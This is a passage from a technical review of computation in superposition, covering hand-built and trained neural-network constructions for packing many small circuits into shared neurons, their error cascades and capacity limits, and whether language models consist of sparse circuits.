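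The baseline is also easy to beat. An error of 0.5 can turn a vector 30 degrees in the wrong direction, and a circuit with errors just below 1 is almost useless in practice. Linsefors and Bushnaq say only that most circuits seem to work fine for the first two or three rotations.

Overlap between circuits is enough to explain the worst-case results for the first rotation, without accumulated noise. An active circuit that shares a neuron with another picks up a sixth of the other's signal. The two constants of 2 have a combined length of 2.83, and the vector can add 1 to that, so the error is at most 3.83/6, or 0.64. This means no circuit can fail on the first rotation when two are active. With three active, a circuit that shares neurons with both of the others can have an error of up to 1.28. A transversal design in blocks of 250 would allow ten copies per neuron, which would reduce this maximum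 to 0.77.

### From leaks to a seizure

The formula failed in the later layers because idle circuits became active. Linsefors and Bushnaq call the resulting cascade a "seizure", which seems to start in the idle circuits' on-indicators and spread from there.

In the first layer, a single active circuit switches on one of the six copies in each of its roughly 75 neighbours, so each neighbour's on-indicator is 1/6, or about 0.17. The step function can remove an error of that size because it is below the threshold of 0.25. When two circuits are active, some idle circuits share a different neuron with each of them, so their indicators are 0.33, which is above the threshold. This happens to about eight idle circuits on a typical input, and to more than 20 when three circuits are active.

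Leaks below the threshold can also cause problems, because each neuron in the large network sums its inputs from 13 circuits and has only one bias to subtract. The matrix *Mˡ* removes the average input from these leaks but not the variation around it. By a rough estimate, the leaked input to an idle neuron in the second layer typically differs from the average by 0.4 or 0.5. The first indicator neuron of each circuit has a bias of −0.5, so a substantial minority of the neurons that hold its copies will activate even when only one circuit is active.

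A circuit on its own would recover from a moderate error. Between 0.25 and 0.75, the step function turns *α* into 2*α* − 0.5, so an indicator of 0.4 becomes 0.3, then 0.1, then 0. Only an indicator above 0.5 would climb towards 1. But in the packed network, every layer adds new leakage. Each neuron that turns on adds to the readings of all 13 circuits that use it and lets their noise through, which turns on more neurons in the next layer. Once an idle circuit's indicator passes about 0.5, its coordinate neurons turn on too, and it behaves like another active circuit.

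The cascade is visible in the number of active neurons. If idle circuits stayed off, each active circuit would switch on only its own 24 neurons, or 2.4% of the layer. The measured fraction rose well above this in many of the settings Linsefors and Bushnaq tried.

The on-indicators of active circuits stay accurate for longer. Interference affects both indicator neurons equally as long as both are on, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The theory predicts no error in these indicators, and there was none in the early layers. They became noisy in later layers, or when more circuits were active or packed into the network. An indicator's error can't exceed 1, because the reading is an average of step functions that each lie between 0 and 1, while the error in the rotating vectors has no such limit.

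### Capacity at this width

The test used 557 circuits, a little over twice the 250 that dedicated packing allows. That is 0.9% of the theoretical limit of (D/d)², or 62,500, but it was already too many for the circuits to perform five rotations reliably. Linsefors and Bushnaq think that better error correction might keep the circuits stable for many more layers, but that fitting in many more circuits would be very difficult.

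The tested network has a T(d/D)² of 0.0089, more than twice the 0.004 below which Linsefors found the theory to work. At this width, 0.004 corresponds to

T = 0.004 × 62,500 = 250,

which is exactly the number that dedicated packing can hold without any interference. In the range where the theory is reliable, then, a network of this size has no need for superposition. Linsefors acknowledged the difficulty, saying that the networks she could run on her laptop left little room for superposition.

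Even the comparison with 250 favours the shared network, since the circuits need on-indicators only because they share neurons. A circuit with its own neurons could compute each coordinate as ReLU(*x*′ + 1), and the next layer could subtract the 1. The circuit would need only two neurons, and its output would be zero whenever its input was zero. Dedicated packing could therefore run 500 plain rotations at once without error, almost as many as the 557 in the test. For circuits that need some kind of on-indicator anyway, 250 remains the right comparison. Linsefors and Bushnaq were testing a general method, and they point out that rotations in particular can be packed in better ways. They also tried one of these and found broadly similar results, with a smaller constant in the average error.

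Wider networks should do better. The table shows how many four-neuron circuits would fit if the constant of 0.004 held at every width. The last column uses the stricter condition that Linsefors and Bushnaq give for large networks, which replaces T with T log T. That column is scaled to give the same 250 circuits at a width of 1,000.

| Width D | Dedicated packing | Constant limit on T(d/D)² | Constant limit on T log T (d/D)² |
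|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 820 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 2.5 million | 1 million |

At a width of 10,000, superposition would fit between six and ten times as many circuits as dedicated packing, but nobody has tested whether the constant holds at that width. The constant probably also depends on how many circuits are active and how many layers they have, and Linsefors's condition includes neither.

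A hand-coded network also shows only what one design can do. In *Challenge*, the later work on memorising token pairs, hand-coded and trained networks with the same architecture could both store a number of facts roughly proportional to their number of weights, but the trained networks stored more facts per weight. Training might likewise find a better way to fit rotation circuits into one network, though the memorising networks have only one layer and so avoid the noise that builds up with depth.

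### Keeping idle circuits off

In the comments, Alex Gibson, who wrote *Ping pong computation in superposition*, asked how many circuits would fit if the network had to prevent the cascade by design. Linsefors replied that errors activate idle circuits only when they grow large enough, and that a wide enough network with enough copies of each neuron should be able to avoid this.

Gibson suggested giving each circuit more on-indicator neurons and averaging them, hoping that their noise would be independent. Linsefors answered that the network already does something like this, since each indicator is spread over six pairs of neurons, and that adding indicator neurons wouldn't make the noise more independent. The layout of the test supports the second point, because a circuit occupies the same positions in every block and so has the same neighbours in each. An additional indicator neuron would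 therefore pick up the same leaks as the existing ones.

More indicator neurons would also take up space. Two more per circuit would raise d from 4 to 6 and Td²/D² from 0.009 to 0.02, which is five times Linsefors's limit. Gibson agreed that the idea makes little sense for circuits this small, but had in mind much wider ones, where a small percentage of extra neurons might be enough. Linsefors accepted that giving more of the network to the indicators and less to the vectors might be an improvement.

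Another option is to stop recalculating the indicators. Gibson proposed using T additional neurons to record which circuits seem to be active before noise builds up. Linsefors objected that a network in superposition doesn't have T extra neurons, but noted that it could store the indicators in superposition at the start and copy them forward unchanged. These would be the correct values rather than estimates, because the input already contains them. The cascade can't reach the indicators because each layer copies each neuron's value without applying any circuit's weights to it.

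Linsefors and Bushnaq expect an early record of which circuits are active to work better for the rotations. They decided against it because it requires the same circuits to stay active from the first layer to the last, and they wanted a method that would also work when later layers determine which circuits to use. Gibson thought that an early record would still help if some circuits switched off along the way, because most of the benefit comes from ruling out the hundreds of circuits that never run. Linsefors doubted that a language model has enough information after its first attention layer to rule out many circuits, while Gibson argued that by then it already has a rough summary of the preceding text.

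The third remedy is to add clean-up layers, like the correction layers that Hänni and colleagues insert between layers of logic gates. Such a layer reads each yes-or-no feature and writes it, as +1 or −1 at random, onto its own random selection of neurons. In a network of width D with *z* active features, each feature gets about √(D/*z*) neurons. Every neuron should then hold a whole number, usually 0, 1 or −1, plus some noise. The layer rounds it using steps of the form

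3 × (ReLU(*x* − 1/3) − ReLU(*x* − 2/3)),

which is 0 below 1/3, 1 above 2/3 and a steep slope in between. Several such steps together make a staircase from −2 to 2, which takes eight ReLUs per neuron and removes any noise smaller than 1/3. Averaging over a feature's neurons, with their signs taken into account, then gives a cleaner value than before. The rounding goes wrong when active features pile up on one neuron and their total falls outside the staircase, but this is rare if few features are active.

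The rotation circuits' step function works on the same principle and uses the same cut-offs as Adler and Shavit, 1/4 and 3/4. But a rotation circuit has to round its indicator in the same layer that computes the rotation, while a clean-up layer only rounds features, with their signs randomised so that leaks tend to cancel. Adding a clean-up layer after every computing layer doubles the depth of the network.

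Linsefors and Bushnaq left clean-up layers out partly because of that drawback and partly because rounding can clean the on-indicators but not the vectors, which can point in any direction. Cleaning only the indicators might still be worthwhile, because if idle circuits stayed off, errors in the vectors should grow at the slow, steady rate the formula predicts.

Cleaning the vectors as well would require restricting them to certain directions. With eight evenly spaced directions, for instance, neighbouring unit vectors are 0.77 apart, so rounding to the nearest one would correct any error below 0.38. But each circuit could then rotate its vector only by multiples of 45 degrees, and the vector would carry three bits of information.

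## Packing without error when one circuit runs at a time

Noise caused every failure in the rotation test, and much of it reached the active circuit through idle ones. In *Ping pong computation in superposition*, published in December 2025, Gibson removes the noise by assuming that exactly one circuit is active on each input (*z* = 1). The construction runs D²/d² circuits with exact outputs, without copying neurons or averaging over them.

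### Two blocks for every circuit

Gibson divides the D neurons in each layer into D/d blocks of d neurons, so that one block can hold all of a circuit's activations. Each circuit has a pair of blocks, (*i*, *j*). Its first layer takes the signal from block *i* to block *j*, its second takes it back to block *i*, and so on. The scheme is named after ping-pong buffers, a pair of memory areas that a program uses alternately. The network's input consists of the circuit's own input and a code for each of the two blocks.

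Take four blocks of two neurons each, and a three-layer circuit assigned to the pair (2, 4). Its input is (1, 2), and its layers compute the following:

1. ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) and ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*)
2. ReLU(*x₁* − 1) and ReLU(4 − *x₁*)
3. ReLU(2*x₁* − *x₂*) and ReLU(*x₂* + 1)

| Layer of the large network | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: load the input into block 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
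| 2: first circuit layer, from block 2 to block 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |
| 3: second circuit layer, from block 4 to block 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 4: third circuit layer, from block 2 to block 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |

A fifth layer copies (3, 2) to the output.

In layer 2, the signal in block 2 also travels to the other blocks, through weights that belong to other circuits. Suppose it gives the neurons in block 3 totals of 5 and −2. The code for block 4 adds a large negative bias, say −100, to every block except block 4. The totals become −95 and −102, and the ReLU sets both to exactly zero. The bias only has to outweigh the largest possible total, so the construction works for any circuits whose activations have an upper limit. In the rotation test, by contrast, the negative biases also applied to active circuits, so they had to be small.

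The weights between two layers form an 8 × 8 matrix, which splits into sixteen 2 × 2 squares, one for each ordered pair of blocks. Dedicated packing uses only the four squares that connect a block to itself and sets the other twelve to zero. Gibson's construction assigns each square to a different circuit, so four blocks hold 16 circuits. Circuits (2, 4) and (4, 2) use the same two blocks but never the same square in the same layer, because where one maps block 2 to block 4, the other maps block 4 to block 2. With D/d blocks, there is one circuit for each ordered pair, including each block paired with itself, for a total of D²/d² circuits.

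### Codes for the blocks

The simplest code for a block is a one-hot list, with a 1 for the chosen block and a 0 for every other block. Two such lists would add 2D/d neurons to each layer. Gibson replaces one list with a binary number, which needs only log₂(D/d) neurons, rounded up.

The block that receives the signal can have the short code, because the code is only used to silence the other blocks. In the example, the four blocks have the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. If each block gets a bias of −100 for every digit in which its code differs from the receiving block's, a signal for block 4 (code 11) gives the four blocks biases of −200, −100, −100 and 0.

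The block that sends the signal needs the long code because that code also supplies the circuit's own biases. Block 4 receives signals for four circuits, each of which may need different biases. With a one-hot list, the weights from the entry for block 2 can be the biases of the circuits that start there. Two binary digits can't replace this list, because a linear map would force the biases for code 11 to equal those for 10 plus those for 01 minus those for 00.

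Sending and receiving blocks change places in every layer, so the codes have to change too. Each digit of the binary code is the sum of the one-hot entries for the blocks that have a 1 in that place. In the other direction, each one-hot entry is a ReLU neuron with a bias that lets it fire only when all the digits match its block's code.

### Exact size and the parameter count

For T = D²/d² circuits with L layers of d neurons, the large network needs L + 2 layers of width

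D + D/d + ⌈log₂(D/d)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The example needs five layers of 14 neurons for its 16 circuits, while dedicated packing would fit seven circuits into that width. A network with 1,000 neurons per layer has room for 198 blocks of four neurons and their codes, which gives 39,204 circuits. The rotation test struggled with 557 circuits of that size at the same width, although it also had to cope with several active at once.

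Gibson compares the construction with a simple parameter count. A layer of width N has N² weights and N biases, while a circuit has d² + d parameters per layer. If every setting of the parameters gave a different function, the large network could hold at most

(L + 2)(N² + N) / (L(d² + d))

circuits. The assumption is only roughly right, since reordering or rescaling neurons can leave a network's function unchanged. For large D, the limit approaches

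(D²/d²) × (1 + 1/d) × (L + 2)/L.

The construction therefore comes close to the limit when the circuits are wide and deep. With D = 1,024 and d = 8, it has 128 blocks, a total width of 1,159 and 16,384 circuits. That is 63% of the exact limit for circuits with five layers (about 26,100) and 84% of the limit for circuits with 50 layers (about 19,400).

Most of the shortfall for shallow circuits comes from the two extra layers. Every circuit's input arrives at the same eight positions. The weights that read those positions, together with the biases, make up only 10,431 of the loading layer's 1.34 million parameters, and every circuit uses the same ones. The last layer also wastes most of its parameters, because the output has a fixed position too. Gibson suspects that this waste isn't specific to the construction and would welcome even an impractical way to avoid it. The 2025 construction has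 no loading layer, but only because it lets each circuit's input enter the network at that circuit's own neurons.

### What Gibson tested

Gibson tested a similar, earlier version on 16,384 randomly initialised one-layer circuits with D = 1,024 and d = 8. It used two one-hot lists instead of the binary codes, so the network was 1,280 neurons wide. Gibson considers one layer sufficient because the output has the same format as the input, so if one layer is exact, the next starts from clean values. That reasoning is sound for exact arithmetic, but the test didn't cover rounding error over many layers. Because the circuits were random, it also doesn't show whether training would produce such an arrangement.

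The restriction to one active circuit matters far more. If circuits (1, 2) and (3, 4) run together, blocks 2 and 4 are both open. Block 2 receives the correct signal from block 1, but it also receives a signal from block 3 at full strength through the weights of the idle circuit (3, 2). Gibson acknowledges that the construction doesn't directly extend to larger *z*, but expects its way of suppressing errors to remain useful.

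One could place *z* complete copies of the network side by side and run one active circuit in each. If D is now the total width and the codes take up little of it, this gives about D²/(*z*²d²) circuits. This is the worst-case formula in *Circuits in Superposition 2* without its logarithm. Three copies in 1,000 neurons would run any three of 4,225 four-neuron circuits without error. But something outside the network would have to send each active circuit's input to a copy that no other circuit was using. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, a circuit's input always enters the same way, whatever other circuits are active.

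### The case for exact designs

Gibson is sceptical of any construction that allows noise in the intermediate layers, because neural networks tend to have large Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input, and the factors of successive layers can multiply. Formulas such as D²/(*z*d²) describe how capacity grows with width but omit these factors, which can determine whether a network of any realistic size works.

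The analysis of noisy circuits assumed that active circuits don't amplify errors relative to their signal. If every layer instead doubled that relative error, noise that entered in layer 2 would be eight times as large by layer 5. By the average-error formula, the number of circuits that fit would fall by a factor of about 21 for five layers and about 9,700 for ten. Capacity would still be proportional to D²/d², but a ten-layer network would have to be almost 100 times as wide to hold as many circuits as without this amplification.

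This is a strong argument against trusting asymptotic formulas at practical sizes, and the rotation test supports it, since the theory held there only where dedicated packing would have done as well. It is a weaker argument against noise in general. The Lipschitz constant describes error growth in the worst direction, and random noise rarely lies in that direction, so typical errors grow more slowly. Circuits can also be built to amplify errors little, as rotations are. Gibson mentions networks with limited Lipschitz constants as a possibility worth using.

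Gibson prefers a design that works perfectly with some probability and otherwise fails badly. A later paper, *Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (2026), describes a trained network that behaves much like this. The network receives a mixture of a few tokens, drawn from a vocabulary much larger than the dimension of its residual stream, and has to give each of them equal probability. A Bloom filter is a compact record of which items are in a set. It never misses an item that is in the set, but it sometimes reports one that isn't.

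In the trained network, each token has its own pattern of neurons, and the hidden layer marks every neuron that belongs to at least one of the given tokens. A token counts as present if its whole pattern is marked. The network makes a mistake when the patterns of the given tokens together cover the pattern of another token, which then receives a similar probability. On most inputs this does not happen, and the given tokens receive nearly equal probabilities.

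Reducing rare failures takes far fewer extra neurons than reducing constant noise. By the standard formula for Bloom filters, halving the rate of false reports takes about 1.4 more neurons for each token in the set, while halving the noise from random directions takes four times the width. However, this network has one layer and only has to identify which tokens are present, so it isn't evidence that general circuits could run this way through many layers.

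### When the input carries the circuit

More than six months after *Ping pong computation in superposition* appeared, an exchange in its comments cast doubt on the problem itself. The framework lets the designer choose a separate linear map to carry each circuit's input into the large network. One participant pointed out that such a map can also carry a message, by multiplying a fixed pattern of zeros and ones by the sum of the circuit's inputs. As long as the sum stays well away from zero, the network can recover the pattern, whose meaning the designer is free to choose.

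The pattern could therefore spell out the circuit's own weights. The large network would then need no stored circuits at all, only a general emulator that reads a description of a circuit and carries it out. A ReLU network can do this. If *x* lies between 0 and B, and *b* is one digit of a weight, then

ReLU(*x* − B(1 − *b*))

is *x* when *b* is 1 and zero when *b* is 0. Adding up these results, each scaled by the value of its digit, multiplies *x* by the weight.

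A five-layer circuit with d = 8 has 360 parameters, or 2,880 bits at eight bits per parameter. An emulator about 3,400 neurons wide could hold this description and do the multiplications, using two layers for each layer of the circuit. It could run any of the roughly 10⁸⁶⁷ circuits that 2,880 bits can describe, whereas the D²/d² limit at that width is about 180,000 circuits.

The limit applies to circuits stored in the large network's weights, so the emulator doesn't refute it. The emulator's circuits are stored in the maps that prepare the input, and the circuit count doesn't include those maps. The participant who raised the objection called the trick silly because a real network would have to store the circuit descriptions somewhere. SupSup's masks inflated its task count in a similar way. A capacity figure therefore means little unless the problem also limits what the input may contain.

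The same participant suggested limiting the input to the circuit's own input and a code of about log T digits, which is long enough to identify one of T circuits but too short to describe it. Gibson's construction can use this format. With 128 blocks, seven binary digits identify the first block and seven identify the second, and these 14 digits are exactly enough to distinguish 16,384 circuits. The loading layer can produce the one-hot list from the first seven. The result of D²/d² circuits therefore doesn't depend on the loophole.

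The other participant agreed that the objection was a good argument against the original setup, and proposed considering only circuits that are very deep relative to the large network's width. A deeper circuit has a longer description, while the input stays the same size. If every number has eight digits, an input of 1,159 numbers can describe at most 16 layers of a circuit with d = 8. For a circuit with 160 layers, the input could carry only a tenth of the description, and the large network's weights would have to supply the rest. The participant conceded that this restriction is "a hacky fix".

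Gibson said in the same discussion that good tasks for comparing constructions are hard to find. The token-pair task in *Challenge* avoids the emulator problem because it fixes the architecture and assigns the labels at random, so the network's weights have to store the answers. To keep the task informative, *Challenge* also makes the hidden layer narrower than the input vocabulary. Without that limit, there is a known construction that is very efficient but that training seems unlikely to find.

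## Training a hundred one-neuron functions into fifty neurons

People designed all the general circuit packings described so far, so it is unclear whether training would produce anything like them. The best evidence comes from a much smaller problem. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied it in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Their network has 100 inputs, 50 hidden neurons without biases and 100 outputs, and each output should equal the ReLU of the matching input. Each function is therefore a one-neuron circuit (d = 1), and dedicated packing would fit only 50 of them. Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average two are active at once.

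### How the loss function decides

When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network in the usual way, by minimising the mean squared error, it computed 50 functions almost perfectly and ignored the other 50, instead of sharing neurons between functions. They then minimised the mean fourth power of the error, an idea they took from Bushnaq, and the network computed all 100 functions with about the same small error.

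A simplified calculation shows why the loss matters so much. Suppose that one input has the value 1 and the rest are zero. With dedicated neurons, half of the inputs cause no error and the other half cause an error of 1, so the average is 0.5 under either loss. If all the functions share neurons, an input of 1 produces some value *s* at its own output and leaks into the other 99. The bound on overlapping directions implies that, with 100 functions and 50 neurons, the squares of these leaks add up to at least *s*² on average. The total squared error is therefore at least

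(1 − *s*)² + *s*²,

which is never below 0.5. Sharing can at best tie with dedicated neurons here, and it usually does worse when several inputs are active, because dedicated neurons never interfere with one another.

The fourth power makes one large error much more costly than many small ones. If all 99 leaks are the same size, the total becomes

(1 − *s*)⁴ + *s*⁴/99.

| Arrangement | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
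|---|---|---|
| Dedicated neurons for half the functions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shared neurons, *s* = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Shared neurons, *s* = 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.0056 |
| Shared neurons, *s* = 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 |

The best output scale for the fourth-power loss is about 0.82, so the network should make its outputs too small. In the trained network, when a single input was active and positive, the corresponding output averaged 0.81 times the correct value, with almost no variation between functions. The close agreement is partly luck, since real leaks are uneven and several inputs are often active together. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also explain the small outputs by noting that shrinking every output shrinks what leaks into the many outputs that should be zero.

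Exponents other than four also spread the errors evenly. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 as well, and measured unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the errors across functions by their mean. Every exponent they tried above 2 gave a value between 0.028 and 0.046. Squared error gave 0.999, close to the value of 1 that results when half of the functions have no error and the other half all have the same error.

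In an earlier version of this task, a network trained with squared error seemed to share neurons between functions. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the architecture in effect added a small mixture of the other inputs to each target. The network lowered its loss by fitting part of that mixture, and its advantage over dedicated neurons disappeared when they removed the mixing term.

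A separate group found the same effect of the loss in larger networks. For *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, they trained one-layer networks with twice as many features as neurons, then calculated how many features can be active before no linear rule with a threshold can be sure of detecting the worst-placed one:

| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Squared error | Untrained random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
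| 50 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 200 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| 400 | 10.5 | 1.1 | 8.9 |

Training with squared error makes some features almost impossible to detect alongside others, as one would expect if the network drops them. The last column is more surprising, because random weights do nearly as well as the fourth-power loss. The advantage of training shrinks from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400, although the wider networks may have needed more than the 50,000 training steps used for every network. These results measure whether features can be detected, which is easier than computing a function of each one accurately.

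### A code of five to seven neurons per function

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then worked out how their network computes the functions. Its input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, one around 0.34 and the other around −0.02. Each input has large weights to a set of five to seven neurons, 5.5 on average, and they call this set the input's codeword. Each neuron belongs to between ten and twelve codewords.

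If one input is 0.8 and the rest are zero, the neurons in its codeword take values of about 0.27 and all the others stay at zero. If the input is −0.8, its codeword's neurons stay at zero and the others receive only about 0.016 each, so the output is close to zero, as it should be for a ReLU. The output weights are nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. Because codewords overlap little, each function's output is read mostly from the neurons in its own codeword.

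The design resembles the hand-built constructions, which also copy each circuit neuron onto several neurons and combine the copies. The trained network uses about as many copies as it could if any two circuits shared at most one neuron. Under that rule, each pair of neurons can belong to at most one codeword. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and 100 codewords of this length contain at least about that many in total. Only a perfect arrangement could satisfy the rule, so some functions probably share two neurons.

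To check that the codewords identify the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim transplanted the activations from one input onto another input's codeword, for every pair of functions with codewords of the same length. The largest output always belonged to the codeword that received the activations, so the exact sizes of the activations do not identify the function. Otherwise, the result is what one would expect if the output weights read each function from its own codeword.

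A stricter test was to rebuild the network from its codewords and just three numbers: one input weight for neurons in the codeword, another for neurons outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse that reads out the result. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained one. The researchers also tried codewords they had generated themselves, in some cases after hundreds of thousands of random swaps to reduce the overlaps.

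| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Designed codewords with equal use of neurons and reduced overlaps | 1.12 |
| The trained network's codewords with three numbers | 1.13 |
| Random codewords with reduced overlaps | 1.36 |
| Designed codewords with equal use of neurons only | 1.67 |
| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| 50 exact functions and a constant offset for the rest | 26 |
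| 50 exact functions and nothing for the rest | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The particular codewords that training found therefore don't matter. Any set that spreads the load evenly and keeps overlaps small works about as well. Linsefors and Bushnaq also required these two properties of their embedding. The best of the designed codewords had five neurons each, so together they use 1,000 of the 1,225 pairs of neurons, which leaves some room to avoid double overlaps.

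The remaining 13% comes from details that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim only partly understand. Letting each input weight vary reduces the loss to 1.05 times that of the trained network. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, perhaps because this reduces the load on them. But crowding can't fully explain the variation, because the best weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron is equally crowded.

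### A dense solution for pairwise ANDs

Training doesn't always produce codewords. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the task from Hänni and colleagues' theorems, computing the AND of every pair of inputs. The 100 yes-or-no inputs formed 4,950 pairs, and three inputs were on at a time in the main experiments. The networks had one hidden layer, usually of 1,000 neurons, and a linear readout for each pair. Newgas weighted the squared error so that the three groups of pairs, those with neither, one or both inputs on, counted equally, because otherwise the network could have done well by always answering no.

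In the theoretical design, each neuron connects to only a random subset of the inputs, but in the trained networks every neuron had a substantial weight for every input. About three quarters of a typical neuron's weights were near 0.1 and the rest were near −0.25, in no apparent pattern.

For any given pair of inputs, the neurons therefore form four groups, depending on the signs of their two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other inputs on, their outputs are as follows:

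| Inputs on | Both weights positive (A) | Only the first positive (B) | Only the second positive (C) | Both negative (E) | 4(A − B − C + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is exactly the AND. A third active input disturbs individual neurons, but averaging over the many neurons in each group removes much of this effect. For every pair of inputs, each neuron falls into one of the four groups, so all 1,000 neurons contribute to all 4,950 outputs. Other combinations of the four groups give other logical functions, such as "exactly one of the two inputs is active".

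Newgas found the same dense pattern in networks with 10,000 neurons, where each AND could have had its own neuron, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain it. One likely reason is weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Reading a value from one neuron with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while reading it from ten neurons with weights of 0.1 adds only 0.1. Spreading each computation as widely as possible therefore reduces the penalty.

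Newgas also argues that the dense solution is more accurate when few inputs are active. By an approximate calculation, the variance of its error grows as *z*²/D, where *z* is the number of active inputs and D is the number of neurons. The variance for the theoretical design grows as *z*/(√D log² *m*), where *m* is the total number of inputs. The dense solution should therefore have the smaller error variance when *z* is less than √D/log² *m*. With 1,000 neurons and 100 inputs, that limit is about 1.5, but three inputs were active. The formula leaves out constant factors, so we can't use it to tell which design is better at this size. The theoretical design would hardly be sparse here, since its rule would connect each neuron to about two thirds of the inputs.

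It is also unclear how much of the solution depended on training. When Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights of the fully trained network improved the loss by only a constant factor. Shi and colleagues note that Hänni and colleagues had already proved a similar result, that a suitable random layer makes every pairwise AND readable. They add that a network doesn't necessarily use a function just because it can be read from a layer. The readout in the main experiment also had about ten million weights, so only the number of neurons was tightly limited.

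### Noise from earlier layers

The two experiments differ in their task, their loss and their use of weight decay, so no single difference explains why one network is sparse and the other dense. Both used noise-free inputs, but a later layer in a packed network would receive noisy ones. In Linsefors' preliminary experiment, circuits connected sparsely to neurons only when the inputs were noisy.

When an idle input is exactly zero, a neuron can have a large weight for it without harm. If idle inputs carry small random values of typical size *η*, each of these weights lets in some noise. Together, *m* idle inputs cause about as much disturbance as *m*·*η*² additional active inputs. In the earlier example with 10,000 circuits, idle circuits had errors of about 0.03, which would correspond to about ten additional active inputs. If only one input is active, the effective number of active inputs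 rises from 1 to 11. By Newgas's formulas, the variance of the error would grow by a factor of 121 in the dense solution but only 11 in the theoretical design.

The results could be compatible if dense wiring works well in a first layer, where inactive inputs are exactly zero, but later layers need sparse wiring to keep noise out, as the theory of interference predicts. A network with several layers might use both kinds of wiring.

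However, sparse wiring can also develop without noise in the inputs, as it did in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's network. Their loss may have had a similar effect to noise by heavily penalizing occasional large collisions between functions. Gibson's network in *Neural networks learn Bloom filters*, which had to identify the tokens in a mixture, also learned sparse patterns from clean inputs. Its loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This loss grows without limit as the probability the network assigns to a correct token approaches zero, so ignoring half of the tokens would produce a very large loss.

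Gibson's network has much in common with the one that computes ReLUs. Its input weights fall into two groups, and the output layer reads each token from exactly the neurons with large weights for that token. In both networks, the large weights vary in size, and nobody has fully explained why they vary as they do. But when two active functions share neurons in the ReLU network, they distort each other's values, whereas overlap between active tokens helps Gibson's network. The overlapping tokens mark fewer neurons in total, so they are less likely to cover the pattern of an absent token by accident.

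Training Newgas's network with noisy inputs, and separately with a fourth-power loss, would show whether either change is enough to make its wiring sparse. Removing weight decay would test the other likely cause.

### Networks with more than one layer

All these networks have only one hidden layer, so they avoid the theory's largest source of interference, which appears from the second layer on. The reduced outputs would also be a problem in a deeper network. If each of five layers reduced its signal to 0.81 of the proper size, only about 35% would be left. Later weights could scale the signal back up, but they would also scale up the leaks.

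The 100 functions are also much simpler than the circuits in the theory. They are all the same function, so the network has to keep their inputs apart but doesn't have to store 100 different sets of weights. Each input also arrives separately. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim first compressed the 100 inputs into 50 dimensions, so that the inputs were in superposition too, the errors became less even, and their spread rose from 0.03 to 0.20. In a version with 1,000 functions, 500 neurons and inputs in 500 dimensions, the spread was 0.06. They didn't check whether either network used codewords.

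The codewords could in principle be used for larger circuits. A commenter suggested dividing the layer into blocks, each wide enough for a whole circuit, and sending each circuit's input to several blocks instead of several neurons. Any block that received only one active input would compute its result exactly, and a cap on the outputs would limit the error from blocks that received more than one. The scheme requires every circuit to compute the same function, as in the experiment, and nobody has shown that training would find it.

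The closest thing to a trained example with more layers is a 2025 experiment, described by Shi and colleagues, in which Adler and colleagues trained two-layer networks on formulas made of pairwise ANDs. They found from the signs of the weights that groups of neurons acted as channels leading to particular outputs, similar to the channels in Adler and Shavit's construction. But these formulas have yes-or-no values, which a network can round, so the experiment doesn't show how training would protect continuous values over many layers.

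Training may also find a shortcut that doesn't use superposition. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network that learned to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. It partly used the expected mechanism, but some of its neurons followed such a shortcut. In its purest form, the shortcut needs only two neurons for any number of pairs. For example, the network can give each pair its own number, add it for the first name and subtract it for the last name. The absolute value of the total, which takes two ReLUs to compute, is then zero only when the names match. This shortcut depends on very precise weights, and it works because the task has a structure that unrelated circuits would lack.

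In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still listed it as an open question whether sharing also arises in networks with several successive layers, and whether training such networks produces anything like Hänni and colleagues' correction layers.

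## Are language models bundles of sparse circuits?

Training can make one-neuron functions share neurons in a toy network, but this doesn't show whether language models contain anything similar. The hypothesis is that a trained model's weights are roughly the sum of many small mechanisms, and that any one input needs only a few of them. A stronger version adds that there are more mechanisms than neurons, so the mechanisms have to share neurons. A model could fit only the weaker version. For example, if it had 3,000 neurons per layer and 500 rarely used mechanisms, every mechanism could have its own neurons.

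The hypothesis makes predictions about a model's weights, its use of neurons and its response to small disturbances:

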